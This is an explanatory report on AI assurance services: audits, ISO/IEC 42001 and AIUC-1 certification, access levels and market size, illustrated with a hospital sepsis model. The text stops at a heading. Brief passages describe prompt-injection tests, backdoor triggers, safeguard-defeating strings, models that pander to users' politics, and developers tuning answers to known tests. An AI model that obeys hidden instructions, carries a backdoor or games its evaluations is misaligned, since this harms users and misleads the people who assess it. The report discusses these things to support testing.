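# AI assurance services: what they offer, what is missing, and how the market could be coordinated

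## What AI assurance is and who takes part in it

AI assurance means measuring and evaluating how trustworthy an AI system is, and telling other people the result. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) and Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* define it in much the same words. It includes tests of a model's accuracy, audits of the company behind it, certification, and reviews by outside experts. Companies that build or use AI do some of this work themselves and can buy it from other firms. The UK government counted more than 520 firms selling it in the British market in 2024.

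A hospital that wants software to warn its staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a typical example of an organization that needs AI assurance. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic patient records, released such a model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported in its documentation that the model's accuracy, measured by AUROC, was between 0.76 and 0.83. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. A coin flip scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

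*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of Epic's models by people outside the company. The sepsis model scored 0.65 across about 920,000 patients. All eleven sites scored below the range Epic had reported, and one hospital's score was 0.54, barely better than chance. Epic's figure was closer for an index that predicts when a patient on the ward will get worse. Epic reported 0.80, and the outside studies found 0.79. For an index that estimates who is near the end of life, Epic reported 0.89 and the outside studies found 0.76, though two of the three studies covered only cancer patients, which may explain part of the gap. Hospitals could tell little from Epic's documentation about which of its figures would hold.

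Epic's claim did hold for the sepsis model it released in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, learned Epic's own AUROC figures, 0.83 to 0.86, on a video call with two of its employees. They then followed 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems and found 0.82 to 0.92. But a model with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms. At the University of Michigan, sepsis occurred in about 41 of every 1,000 visits analysed. With the alarm set to catch 60% of cases, the model flags about 25 of those 41 visits and 17% of the other 959, or about 163, so roughly 13% of the alerts are right. In Oregon, where sepsis was more common and the model made fewer false alarms, the share was 26%. A hospital therefore has to find out whether the vendor's figure holds among its own patients and whether it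 measures what matters to the nurses who will answer the alerts.

### Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation

An *evaluation* is a test of what a system does. Wong and colleagues carried one out when they measured the model and published the numbers without setting a pass mark. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of work, uses the plainer word "testing".

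In an *audit*, the auditor gathers information about a system or an organisation and judges how far it meets requirements set beforehand. If the hospital's contract required an AUROC of at least 0.80 on its own patients and set a limit on false alarms, an auditor could report whether the model complied. Without such a clause, the auditor could still measure the model's performance but would have no criteria to judge it against.

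*Certification* is a written statement by an outside body that something, which may be an organisation rather than a product, meets a set of requirements. In 2026 the Joint Commission, a US non-profit that reviews hospitals, began certifying them for responsible use of AI. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a network in New Jersey, announced in July that it was the first to earn the certificate, after a review of how it manages AI safety, oversight, privacy, transparency and staff training. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman points out that the programme does not evaluate or certify individual AI products. The certificate is therefore some evidence that a hospital has sensible procedures for choosing and monitoring a sepsis model, but no evidence that the model works. ISO/IEC also note in their definitions that certification is not a legal guarantee.

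*Accreditation* is formal confirmation that a body that certifies, tests or inspects others is competent, impartial and consistent. Everyday usage is looser. For example, the Joint Commission is best known for "accrediting" hospitals, but in ISO/IEC's terms this would be certification, because hospitals treat patients rather than check the work of others.

AI specialists do not all use "audit" and "assurance" in the same way. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use "audit" for a check on outcomes, usually done after a system is in use and aimed at finding fault. They use "assurance" for a broader, more constructive process that also examines how the system was built and continues throughout its life. ISO/IEC do not make this distinction, and under their definition an auditor can examine a company's procedures as well as its product. Anyone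 who receives an "audit report" on an AI system should therefore check what the auditor examined.

### Why an outside check carries weight

ISO/IEC classifies checks by who performs them. A *first-party* check comes from the maker, like Epic's own figures. A *second-party* check comes from the customer or somebody else with a user's interest, and a *third-party* check comes from a person or body that is independent of the maker and has no such interest. A check by a hired consultant is still first-party if the maker controls the consultant's work. The study by Wong and colleagues is arguably second-party, because most of its authors work at institutions that use the model. Kim and colleagues define third-party more broadly, as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which, read literally, would include a colleague from another department.

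The distinction matters because the seller knows things the buyer cannot see. Epic knows which hospitals supplied its training data (a small number, according to Patel and colleagues) and how the model behaved in trials. The hospital sees a range of numbers in a document from a company that earns more when the numbers are good. Those numbers can mislead even if nobody lies. The first sepsis model used antibiotic orders among its predictors, which Wong and colleagues list among the possible reasons for its poor performance elsewhere. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a model can appear accurate by flagging patients whom doctors have already begun to treat.

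The hospital can close part of the gap itself. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, recommends that hospitals test AI tools on their own patients even when the tools carry the CE mark, which signals that a product meets EU requirements. According to ASTP, the US health department's technology office, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, and Healthcare Dive reports from the same survey that 82% of those hospitals had evaluated their tools for accuracy. Wong and colleagues nevertheless write that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them. These statements can both be true, because hospitals that reported an evaluation may have done anything from a year of careful measurement to a brief review of the vendor's slides.

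Even a careful hospital can test only a model's outputs. It may never see the training data, and hundreds of other hospitals will repeat the same tests. It also has a reason to favor a positive result, because it has already paid for the system and trained its staff to use it. An outside assessor can do the general part of the testing once for many buyers, and may see confidential material that the vendor would never show a customer. Its verdict is also more credible because it is neither selling the system nor justifying a purchase, but only to the extent that it has no other interest in the result. ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another party's control and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome, and an assessor can have one without the other. For example, a firm that the vendor doesn't control may still favor the vendor because it hopes to be hired again.

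Accountants have provided assurance for much longer, and the early policy documents on AI assurance borrowed from them. These documents are no longer current, but they established much of the vocabulary. The UK Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021) adopted the accountants' five elements of an engagement: three parties (the one responsible for the subject, the practitioner who checks it, and the user who relies on the result), an agreed subject, suitable criteria, enough good evidence, and a conclusion. The aim was "justified trust", meaning that people trust a system and the system deserves it. This requires someone to assess whether the system is trustworthy and then explain the evidence in a form that others can use. In the United States, *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024), part of an accountability report by NTIA, the Commerce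 Department's telecommunications and information agency, found that the supply of capable evaluators lagged behind AI. NTIA wanted certification for auditors, but warned that very strict independence rules could leave too few people qualified to do the work.

### The chain of trust

Once the hospital has an outside verdict, it still needs a reason to believe the assessor. Older industries provide that reason through a chain of checks, and one such chain now exists for AI. In the UK, it works as follows.

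1. **A standard sets out what good practice is.** ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the first international standard for how an organisation manages its AI: leadership, risk management, controls, monitoring and improvement. ISO publishes standards but does not certify anybody against them.
2. **An assessor checks an organisation against the standard.** Here the assessor is a certification body, which audits the organisation and issues the certificate. It has standards of its own to meet. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* lists ISO/IEC 17021-1, on competence, impartiality and consistency, and ISO/IEC 42006, which since 2025 has added requirements specific to AI.
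3. **An accreditation body checks the assessor.** UKAS, the national accreditation service, does this in the UK. In September 2025 UKAS was observing certifiers at work in Britain, the United States, China and India. It gave its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 to BSI, the British Standards Institution, as BSI (2025) announced that November.
4. **Government or mutual recognition stands behind the accreditation body.** ISO/IEC name government, contracts and plain market acceptance among the possible sources of its authority. Across borders, accreditation bodies agree to recognise one another's work, a principle that UKAS sums up as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". Two world associations, IAF and ILAC, used to run separate agreements of this kind. As IAF (2026) explained, a single body called Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated is replacing them with one.

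The international arrangements at the top of the chain are much older than the AI standards and serve many other industries. For AI, the weaknesses are lower down, beginning with the standard. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation is run, and none of the standards in the chain specifies how accurate a sepsis model must be. A vendor could hold a valid certificate and still sell a model that scores 0.65. The UK government acknowledged in 2025 that technical standards for AI systems, and for the people who assure them, were still developing. It also worried that certifying assurance methods too early would suggest that experts agreed on them when they did not.

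The assessors are a second weak point. The UK government described the quality of their services as "currently unclear". Certificates of skill in AI assurance existed, but none came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. Assessors also complained that they could not get the information they needed. Some clients feared revealing commercial secrets, and others did not know what to share and worried about exposing too much.

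UKAS has since finished its pilot and now takes applications for ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation through its normal process. But the scheme only covers firms that certify management systems. It doesn't cover laboratories or research groups that measure how often a sepsis model is right, which is the measurement the hospital needed most.

### The participants

| Who | Part in assurance | Examples |
|---|---|---|
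| Developers | Build the system, run the first tests, hold the data and documents that an assessor needs | Epic Systems |
| Deployers | Buy the system, put it to use, can test it on their own cases | Hospitals, employers, public agencies |
| Specialist assessors | Sell tests, bias audits and risk assessments of AI | Holistic AI |
| Accounting and certification firms | Apply audit methods from finance, quality management and security | BSI, LRQA, Schellman |
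| Non-profit evaluators and academics | Write audit criteria, test systems, publish findings | ForHumanity, university researchers |
| Government institutes | Study the risks of advanced AI and develop ways to test for them | UK AI Security Institute |
| Standards and accreditation bodies | Write the criteria; check the assessors | ISO and IEC; UKAS |
| Insurers and investors | Ask for evidence before they provide cover or money | |
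| People affected | Live with the system's decisions and mistakes | Patients, job applicants |

Some organisations appear in more than one row. BSI is the UK's national standards body, and it also sells certification and offers tests of algorithms and datasets. Governments write the rules and are also large buyers of AI.

Insurers and investors are relative newcomers to AI assurance. The British technology trade association techUK reports in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (June 2026) that investors now require assurance evidence when they examine a company, and that insurers consider it when deciding on cover. techUK leads the industry group in a government-backed consortium on AI assurance, so it has an interest in describing demand as strong.

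The people affected by an AI system have the least say in its assurance. In CDEI's table of what each participant does to demonstrate that a system is trustworthy, the entry for affected individuals was "N/A". The table included them only as people who need to understand enough about the AI to exercise their rights. Partnership on AI argues that information about assurance has to reach affected communities and governments as well as the organisations that buy AI. Patients at Hackensack Meridian Health can get this information by asking their care team to explain how AI may support their care.

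## Choosing among the services on offer

A hospital that wants outside help with its sepsis model can choose among several services, depending on what it wants to know. To find out whether the model is accurate for its own patients, it needs someone to test the model. A management system certificate is useful evidence of whether the vendor runs its AI work carefully. To find out whether last month's update made the alerts worse, the hospital needs repeated testing.

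Assurance services sold under the same name can differ, depending partly on the size of the seller. For *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024), the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of UK regulators, interviewed firms that sell assurance. Larger firms tended to offer a full technical audit, and smaller, less experienced ones a lighter review of governance. A buyer who orders an "AI audit" could therefore get a review of policies and paperwork without anyone running the model.

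Buyers also know some services much better than others. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a market study by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), surveyed 1,347 business leaders in seven industries. Almost all had heard of risk assessments (98%) and performance testing (94%), but only 62% knew of bias audits and 35% of red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

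These are the main kinds of service:

| Service | What it examines | How often | Who issues the result | Time and cost | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software for testing and monitoring | A model's outputs, or an organisation's records of its AI | Continuously, or whenever the user runs it | Nobody outside; the user reads the results | Some tools are free, others need a subscription | Whether the user chose a suitable measure |
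| Technical audit of models and data, such as BSI's | Algorithms, models and datasets | Once, unless the buyer orders more | The firm that did the testing | Price on request | Performance on other data or after an update |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | How an organisation manages its AI | Three-year cycle with yearly checks | A certification body | Price depends on the organisation's size and scope | How accurate or safe any one model is |
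| AIUC-1 certification of an AI agent | The agent's response to attacks and difficult requests; the company's controls | Technical tests at least every quarter | AIUC, with evidence from an outside auditor | Typically 4–8 weeks | Behaviour in situations that the tests leave out |
| SOC 2 examination paired with AIUC-1 | Controls over information systems, plus everything in the row above | Agent tests every quarter | An accountant writes the SOC 2 report; AIUC issues the certificate | In pilot; full launch expected in early 2027 | Risks outside the agreed scope |
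| Advisory review | Plans, policies and risks, and sometimes the model | Whenever the client asks | The adviser, usually to the client alone | Price on request | That an independent party has confirmed the client's claims |

Most assessors quote a price only once they know the scope, so buyers have few public prices to compare. Certification can be slow and expensive, as it has been under the Common Criteria, an older international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. According to a 2021 survey cited by the UK government, certification under the scheme took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the cost.

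### Testing tools, technical audits and advice

Some software keeps track of an organisation's AI, and some measures how the AI performs. Credo AI, an American company, sells a platform that keeps a register of a client's AI systems and vendors, looks for AI that staff use without approval, and scores risks. Singapore's media and technology regulator publishes software for testing models. A hospital could use monitoring software to compare the sepsis alerts with the eventual diagnoses every week, and might then notice "model drift", the loss of accuracy that can follow when patients or treatments change.

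The software calculates only what the user asks for. If the hospital counts every alert about a patient with sepsis as a success, including alerts about patients doctors were already treating, the results will look good even though nurses learned nothing new from those alerts. The check also isn't independent, because the vendor or the hospital runs it.

In a technical audit, outside specialists do the testing. The UK government gives BSI's Algorithm Auditing and Dataset Testing service as an example. BSI examines algorithms, models and datasets to verify that a system performs as intended, and follows technical standards so that its results are consistent and reproducible. It tests for bias using ISO/IEC 24027, which describes ways to measure bias at each stage of a system's life. Of the services in the table, this one comes closest to what the hospital needed for its sepsis model.

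The audit's value to the hospital still depends on who orders it. A vendor could commission an audit that uses data from the same hospitals that supplied the training data, and other hospitals would learn little from a good score. The result also applies only to the version that BSI tested.

Advice is the broadest category. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* lists services that US accounting firms already offer, from assessments of how an AI system may affect people to tests of whether a model meets set criteria. An adviser is most useful before a purchase. The hospital might want help listing the AI systems it already uses, deciding which could hurt someone, and drafting a contract clause that an auditor can later check.

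CPABC, the accountants' body for British Columbia, acknowledges in *The trust problem with AI* that clear and consistent criteria for auditing AI are still emerging, so two advisers may reach different conclusions about the same system. Many of the firms DRCF interviewed also help fix the problems they find. Clients may welcome that, but outsiders should not read the resulting report as an independent assessment.

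### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure as ISO's better-known standards for quality and information security. An organisation that follows it decides which of its activities the management system will cover, adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibility to named people. It assesses the risks of its AI and the possible effects on people, trains staff, audits itself and corrects what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls covering areas such as data, documentation, suppliers and the life cycle of AI systems. The organisation chooses the controls that apply to it and records its reasons for leaving out the rest.

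One of these controls requires the organisation to define and document how it will test an AI system and by what criteria, but it sets no pass mark. Suppose a vendor of sepsis software requires an AUROC of at least 0.60 on data from three hospitals. The software scores 0.65, the vendor files the result, and a manager approves the release. An auditor could find all of this in order, because the vendor had a procedure, followed it and kept records. A good auditor may ask how the vendor arrived at 0.60 and whether that fits the vendor's own risk assessment. But the standard gives the auditor no minimum score to apply, and the auditor does not run the model on patients.

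On safety, the standard requires the vendor to consider how a missed case of sepsis could harm a patient and to decide what to do about it. The auditor checks that the vendor did this and acted on its decisions. The vendor largely judges for itself whether the remaining danger is acceptable.

Three practical limits widen the gap between the certificate and the model:

- **Scope.** The certificate covers only the activities named on it. A large vendor can certify one division and leave out the one that makes the hospital's software.
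- **Sampling.** Auditors read some of the files on some of the systems. A certified company may sell a model whose file no auditor has opened.
- **Timing.** Certifiers work in three-year cycles, with a surveillance audit in each of the years between full audits. A vendor can update a model many times between visits.

Supporters of the standard can reply that careful organisations build better models. A vendor with a working complaints process, for example, is more likely to notice when its model fails at a hospital and to fix it. This is a good reason to prefer the certified vendor when two models have done equally well in tests, but certification cannot replace the tests. The certificates are also new. According to the assessor Sensiba, ANAB, a US accreditation body, first accredited a certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024. No company's certificate under ANAB's scheme has yet completed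 a full three-year cycle.

### Certifying AI agents

An AI agent is software that uses a model to take actions, such as sending messages or changing records, with little supervision. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, points out that an agent's mistake can spread through every system the agent is connected to. An agent that handles patients' messages might cancel an appointment or send a record to the wrong person before anyone checks, whereas a sepsis model only raises an alert for a nurse to judge.

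AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents created by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also sells insurance for agents. Its six parts cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. In an assessment, the company being assessed and its auditor first decide which agent they will examine and go through its design. The auditor then looks for gaps between the company's practices and the standard, and the company fixes them. The process typically takes four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

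An approved audit firm examines the company's policies, processes and controls. BSI and the American firm Schellman both do this, according to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. AIUC runs the technical tests itself and issues the certificate. The tests include thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, according to Fieldguide (2026), a maker of audit software that earned the certificate in May.

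KPMG announced in August 2026 that one of its own AI platforms had passed certification after more than 900 technical tests. The tests covered harmful content, high-risk subjects, hallucinations (in which a model makes up facts) and prompt injection (in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read). To test a hospital's messaging agent for prompt injection, a tester might send it a patient's letter containing a hidden instruction to forward the patient's file. To test for hallucinations, the tester might ask for the opening hours of a clinic that does not exist.

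An agent that passes a large number of tests may still fail often in use. If an agent passes all 900 of a set of independent tests, there is 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below about 3 in 900, or 0.33%. At that rate, an agent that handled 10,000 messages a day could still fail 33 times a day. The true number may be much lower, because real messages are mostly easier than adversarial ones. But the calculation holds only for situations like those in the tests, and attackers look for new ones.

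AIUC retests certified agents at least every three months and updates its standard every quarter to keep up with new attacks and incidents. Frequent testing also helps because a company may replace the model inside its agent at any time, and a yearly audit could miss the change for many months. Even with quarterly tests, a change could go untested for up to three months, so a buyer should ask when the agent was last tested and whether the company has changed it since.

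The buyer should also know that AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. For ISO/IEC 42001, separate bodies write the standard, issue the certificates and check the certifiers. AIUC has some reason to be strict because, as an insurer, it loses money when an agent it has approved causes damage, but it also earns more when more companies pass. Some customers also influence the rules. KPMG said it would join the group of more than 250 corporate security leaders who help shape AIUC-1.

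#### The pairing with SOC 2

In October 2026 AIUC announced a joint offering with the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes it as a SOC 2 examination combined with AIUC-1 certification and quarterly retests. In a SOC 2 report, a licensed accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls over its information systems. Many businesses ask for one before they trust a supplier with their data. In a "Type 2" report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months.

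The two checks overlap little. An accountant writing a SOC 2 report might look at who can open the customer database and whether the company removes access when staff leave. Those controls don't affect whether the company's agent will obey an instruction hidden in an email. Some suppliers had already combined the two checks without a joint product. Fieldguide, for example, added AIUC-1 to its existing ISO/IEC 42001 certification and SOC 2 Type 2 report.

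The AICPA and AIUC call their AI assurance certification the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Buyers cannot rely on it widely yet because it is still in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027. The AICPA is also revising the criteria for SOC 2 and is taking comments until mid-January (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Anyone who receives a SOC 2 report in the next year or two should check which version of the criteria the accountant used.

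Whether a service is "comprehensive" also depends on the scope of each engagement. Desai, who runs Schellman and so profits from this work, warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system, and advises executives to ask who did the assessment, how well qualified they were, and which safeguards it covered or excluded. A hospital could ask any of the sellers in the table these questions, including Schellman.

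### How reliable the tools are

People who build or publish assurance tools can also choose bad measures. The UK government wrote in 2025 that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. The figure comes from *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a study for the World Privacy Forum, an American non-profit. *Risky Analysis* counted something narrower than the government's sentence suggests.

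Kaye and Dixon reviewed tools that governments and international organisations had published, promoted or listed, including written guidance and questionnaires as well as software. VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds* puts the total at 18, so 38% corresponds to seven. A tool counted as faulty if it mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three measures that researchers had criticised. A guidance document that only named one of these measures would therefore count the same as a program that used it to judge people.

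One of the measures was the four-fifths rule from US employment guidelines. If an employer hires 50% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the ratio is 0.6, which is below 0.8 and suggests possible discrimination. The rule is a rough screen for American hiring, not an accepted test for other decisions elsewhere, such as a loan in another country. The other two, SHAP and LIME, are methods for estimating how much each input contributed to a model's output. They can help a specialist investigate a model, but their explanations are approximations and can mislead.

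The 38% is not an estimate of the share of commercial products that are faulty, because the sample was small, Kaye and Dixon did not choose it at random, and their research ended in October 2023. Even if the sample of 18 had been random, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 64%.

The study shows that a tool can have official backing and still contain a poor measure. Kaye and Dixon also found at least 12 entries with such measures in the OECD's public catalogue of AI tools, and quality checks on the tools were inconsistent. Some of the tools came from companies such as Microsoft, IBM and Google, which also build the kind of AI systems that the tools measure. A buyer should ask which measure a tool uses and why it suits their case.

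Later work by the World Privacy Forum consists of case studies rather than a new count. In Chile, officials who used a government template for buying AI were unsure how to weigh a supplier's price against the risk of discrimination. Perfect measurements would not solve this problem, because no tool can decide how much extra to pay for a fairer system. Kaye's *What We Learn When We Put AI Governance Tools to Use*, also from the World Privacy Forum, discusses further research on tools in practice.

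### The size of the market

DSIT estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK in 2024. Together they employed about 12,572 people and produced about £1.01 billion of gross value added, which is the value of their output minus the goods and services they bought to produce it. The study left out universities and non-profits because they do not sell commercial services.

A buyer who wants an independent assessor has far fewer than 524 to choose from:

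| Kind of firm | Number |
|---|---|
| Specialised AI assurance companies | 84 |
| AI developers | 225 |
| Diversified firms, which also sell other services | 182 |
| In-house adopters, which use AI themselves | 33 |
| Total | 524 |

The largest group, 43% of the total, also builds AI. The specialists produced £0.36 billion of the value added, and most of them were small or very small. An earlier government study found only 17 specialists in 2023. The number has probably grown quickly, though some of the increase may reflect a more thorough search.

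The UK government's 2025 roadmap gives two totals: more than 524 companies "operating in the market" and an estimated 161 "UK-based assurance firms". The wording suggests that the larger number includes foreign companies that sell in Britain, while the smaller covers only firms based there. Which number to use depends on whether one wants to know how many suppliers a British buyer could call or how large the domestic industry is. The 84 specialists are UK-based, and if the 161 include all of them, they make up about half of that total.

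The forecasts for 2035 differ because they make different assumptions about the use of AI. DSIT's forecast of £6.53 billion assumes that the market will keep growing at about the rate of the previous five years, even if many of today's obstacles remain. The later forecast of £18.8 billion depends on removing the barriers to widespread adoption of AI. From £1.01 billion in 2024, the market would have to grow by about 18% a year to reach the lower figure and about 30% a year to reach the higher one. Organisations buy assurance for AI that they use or sell, so both forecasts depend largely on how widely AI is adopted.

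Even present demand is hard to measure. In 2024, DSIT put the gap between the market's turnover and what customers might be willing to spend at £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion. That estimate also predates much of the certification business, since Britain then had no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) still relied on the 2024 estimate in January 2026.

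Figures for other countries are rougher. DSIT concluded that the British market was larger, relative to the size of the economy, than those of the United States, Germany and France. Karner and colleagues quote a forecast that the world market for AI assurance technology will reach $276 billion by 2030, while DSIT cites an estimate of $184 billion for the entire global AI industry in 2024. The forecast therefore assumes either enormous growth or a very wide definition of assurance, and it is not directly comparable with the British figures.

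### Gaps by sector

Assurance firms find most of their customers in industries that already check for risk. DSIT names financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals as the main markets for specialised firms, and some managers who work on self-driving vehicles already knew assurance methods from vehicle testing. In 2024 the firms that DRCF interviewed were using general frameworks, and standards for specific sectors were only starting to emerge, in high-risk areas such as biometrics and healthcare. Large firms could lack experts in narrow fields such as facial recognition or hiring software, and small firms could lack the staff for tailored work.

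Defence and security organisations differ greatly, according to 15 interviews with officials and suppliers that Karner and colleagues conducted for Imperial College London and the Alan Turing Institute. Britain's intelligence agencies adopted AI before many outside firms sold assurance, so they built their own tools. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, has released one of them, Bailo, as free software. Bailo stores a "model card" for each model, which is a standard record of what the model is and how it should be used. Each card then goes through a technical review and a policy review. One interviewee thought that assurance in national security was "generally done well", though outsiders can hardly check this.

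The armed forces depend more on suppliers. Interviewees described "pockets of excellence" in equipment testing, but thought methods for testing AI were immature and the forces lacked technical staff and secure computers. Several called outside firms "critical". The Ministry of Defence has set up a Model Arena, in which companies compete to demonstrate their models on military tasks. Officials can use it to compare models, but testing AI this way is much harder once it is part of a larger system such as an aircraft. Funding is another obstacle, since much of the money for autonomous systems will not arrive until 2027.

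Police forces have no common approach to assurance. For live facial recognition, they had the National Physical Laboratory test accuracy and bias, and the laboratory passed work on to a private company. A force cannot describe a sensitive operation to all 524 firms in the market, so it tends to return to the same few that already have clearance.

The interviews also showed that what firms sell does not always match what these organisations need. Some suppliers focus on the most advanced AI models, while the police and armed forces use many simpler systems that also need checking. Suppliers, like assessors elsewhere, often cannot see the training data or learn how a client will use a system. Official guidance calls for "safety" and "responsible AI" but sets no minimum requirements for each use, so assessors do not know what to test against. Some buyers assume that any system on sale has already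 passed a check.

One official hoped that the government would instead set the criteria and thresholds, contractors would test their systems against them, and the government would validate the results with its own staff or another outside firm. This would remove some of the guesswork for suppliers, but it would require officials who can write the criteria. Karner and colleagues found that government buyers struggle to explain what assurance they need.

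## Agreeing the scope, the criteria, the access and the report

An assessor can only answer the question in the contract, so a buyer has to work out what assurance it needs before the assessor starts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends in *Best Practice* (2026) that evaluators settle why they are testing, then exactly what they will measure and leave out. The network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, wrote this guidance for automated tests of language models, but the same order works for a sepsis model or a review of a company.

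### The terms of an engagement

The hospital and the assessor first agree on the claim to be checked. "The model is accurate" is too vague. Checking "the model has an AUROC of at least 0.80 on our patients" takes only patient records and the model's scores, while checking "patients get antibiotics sooner because of the alerts" takes a study of what doctors and nurses do. Even a claim about accuracy depends on which errors matter most to the buyer. In the network's example, a company that uses AI in hiring may want to avoid rejecting strong candidates or to avoid accepting weak ones. A hospital similarly has to weigh missed cases against false alarms.

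They then decide whether the system is the model alone or also includes the alarm threshold, the screen that shows the alerts and the nurses who answer them. A model can pass its test while its alerts go to a screen that nobody watches. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls judging a whole system by one of its parts an "abstraction error". The contract should also name the version and its settings, because the vendor may be selling a different version by the time the report comes out.

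The parties should next agree the criteria, including the measure, the pass mark and the patients they apply to, before anyone sees results. A client that sets all the criteria can pick ones it already knows it will meet, which is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own. If software will grade the answers, as it often does in tests of language models, someone should compare a sample of its grades with human judgements.

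Only then can the assessor list the evidence it needs. The UK government groups it under five headings:

- requirements that set the limits of the system's use, such as adults on general wards
- inputs and outputs, including training data
- the algorithm and its parameters
- oversight and changes, such as monitoring, updates and repairs
- documents on how the organisation manages the system

Checking a claim rarely requires all five. The assessor needs outputs and patient records to check an AUROC, but needs the change records and probably a conversation with the engineers to check that the vendor tests every update. A short, specific request is also harder for the client to refuse and less likely to expose secrets the assessor doesn't need.

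The parties should agree on who may see the result before the assessment produces one, since a vendor that can veto publication will most want to do so when the result is bad. Brundage and colleagues suggest a full report for the board, executives and sometimes regulators, and a summary or redacted version for everyone else. The company gets a chance to correct factual errors but has no influence over the conclusions.

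Finally, they agree what will trigger a repeat. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding include the conditions under which it holds, and lapse when they change. For the sepsis model, the triggers could be a new version, a different alarm threshold, use on a new group of patients, or a death after a missed alert. A fixed expiry date is a useful backstop, because the patients may change gradually without any event triggering a review.

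### Levels of access

Specialists describe access to a model by colour. With *black-box* access, an assessor can choose inputs and see outputs. *Grey-box* access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. *White-box* access covers everything inside the model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access to things like training data, code and the developer's own test results. Assessors can also work from documents alone or interview staff.

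| Access | Claims it can support | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | The organisation has procedures and keeps records of following them | The model is less accurate than its documentation, like Epic's first sepsis model |
| Querying the system (black-box) | The system performs well or badly on cases like those tested | A backdoor, which makes the model misbehave when it meets a rare phrase |
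| Some internals (grey-box) | How close the model came to giving another answer | A string of apparent nonsense that defeats the safeguards and is easier to find with full internals |
| All internals (white-box) | What the model has learned, and how it behaves under the strongest attacks | Test questions in the training data, so that a good score reflects memory |
| Training data, code and internal tests | Where the data came from, and what the developer knew | Bad behaviour that shows up only when the finished system runs |
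| Staff | Who made each decision and why, and whether people follow the procedures | A mistake by a team that has since left |

The line between "grey-box" and "white-box" access is not precise. Casper and colleagues count retraining a model on new examples as white-box access, while *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes simpler forms of it as grey-box. A contract should therefore list what the assessor may do rather than promise "grey-box access".

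*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says that every audit should include at least black-box access, because outputs are concrete evidence of how the audited system behaves. They may be the best evidence available for a claim about average accuracy. The hospital would learn much less from reading the sepsis model's code than from running the model on last year's patients.

Black-box tests provide much weaker support for a claim that something never happens. If a phrase that triggers a backdoor occurs in one in a million ordinary messages, an assessor who tries 10,000 has about a 1% chance of encountering it. Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

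They give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a language model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can compare the model's answers to users who call themselves conservative or liberal, but only on the questions asked. White-box access also lets the auditor train a simple program to predict the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the program fails, the model is less likely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics on other questions. This is not proof, because the program may have missed a pattern. Most evidence for the value of white-box methods comes from models whose weights are public. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet tried such methods on closed models.

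Evaluators need information and time as well as access to the model. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones. Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three "Access Levels". These are separate from the AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence a frontier AI audit supports.

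### Why developers refuse, and what can reassure them

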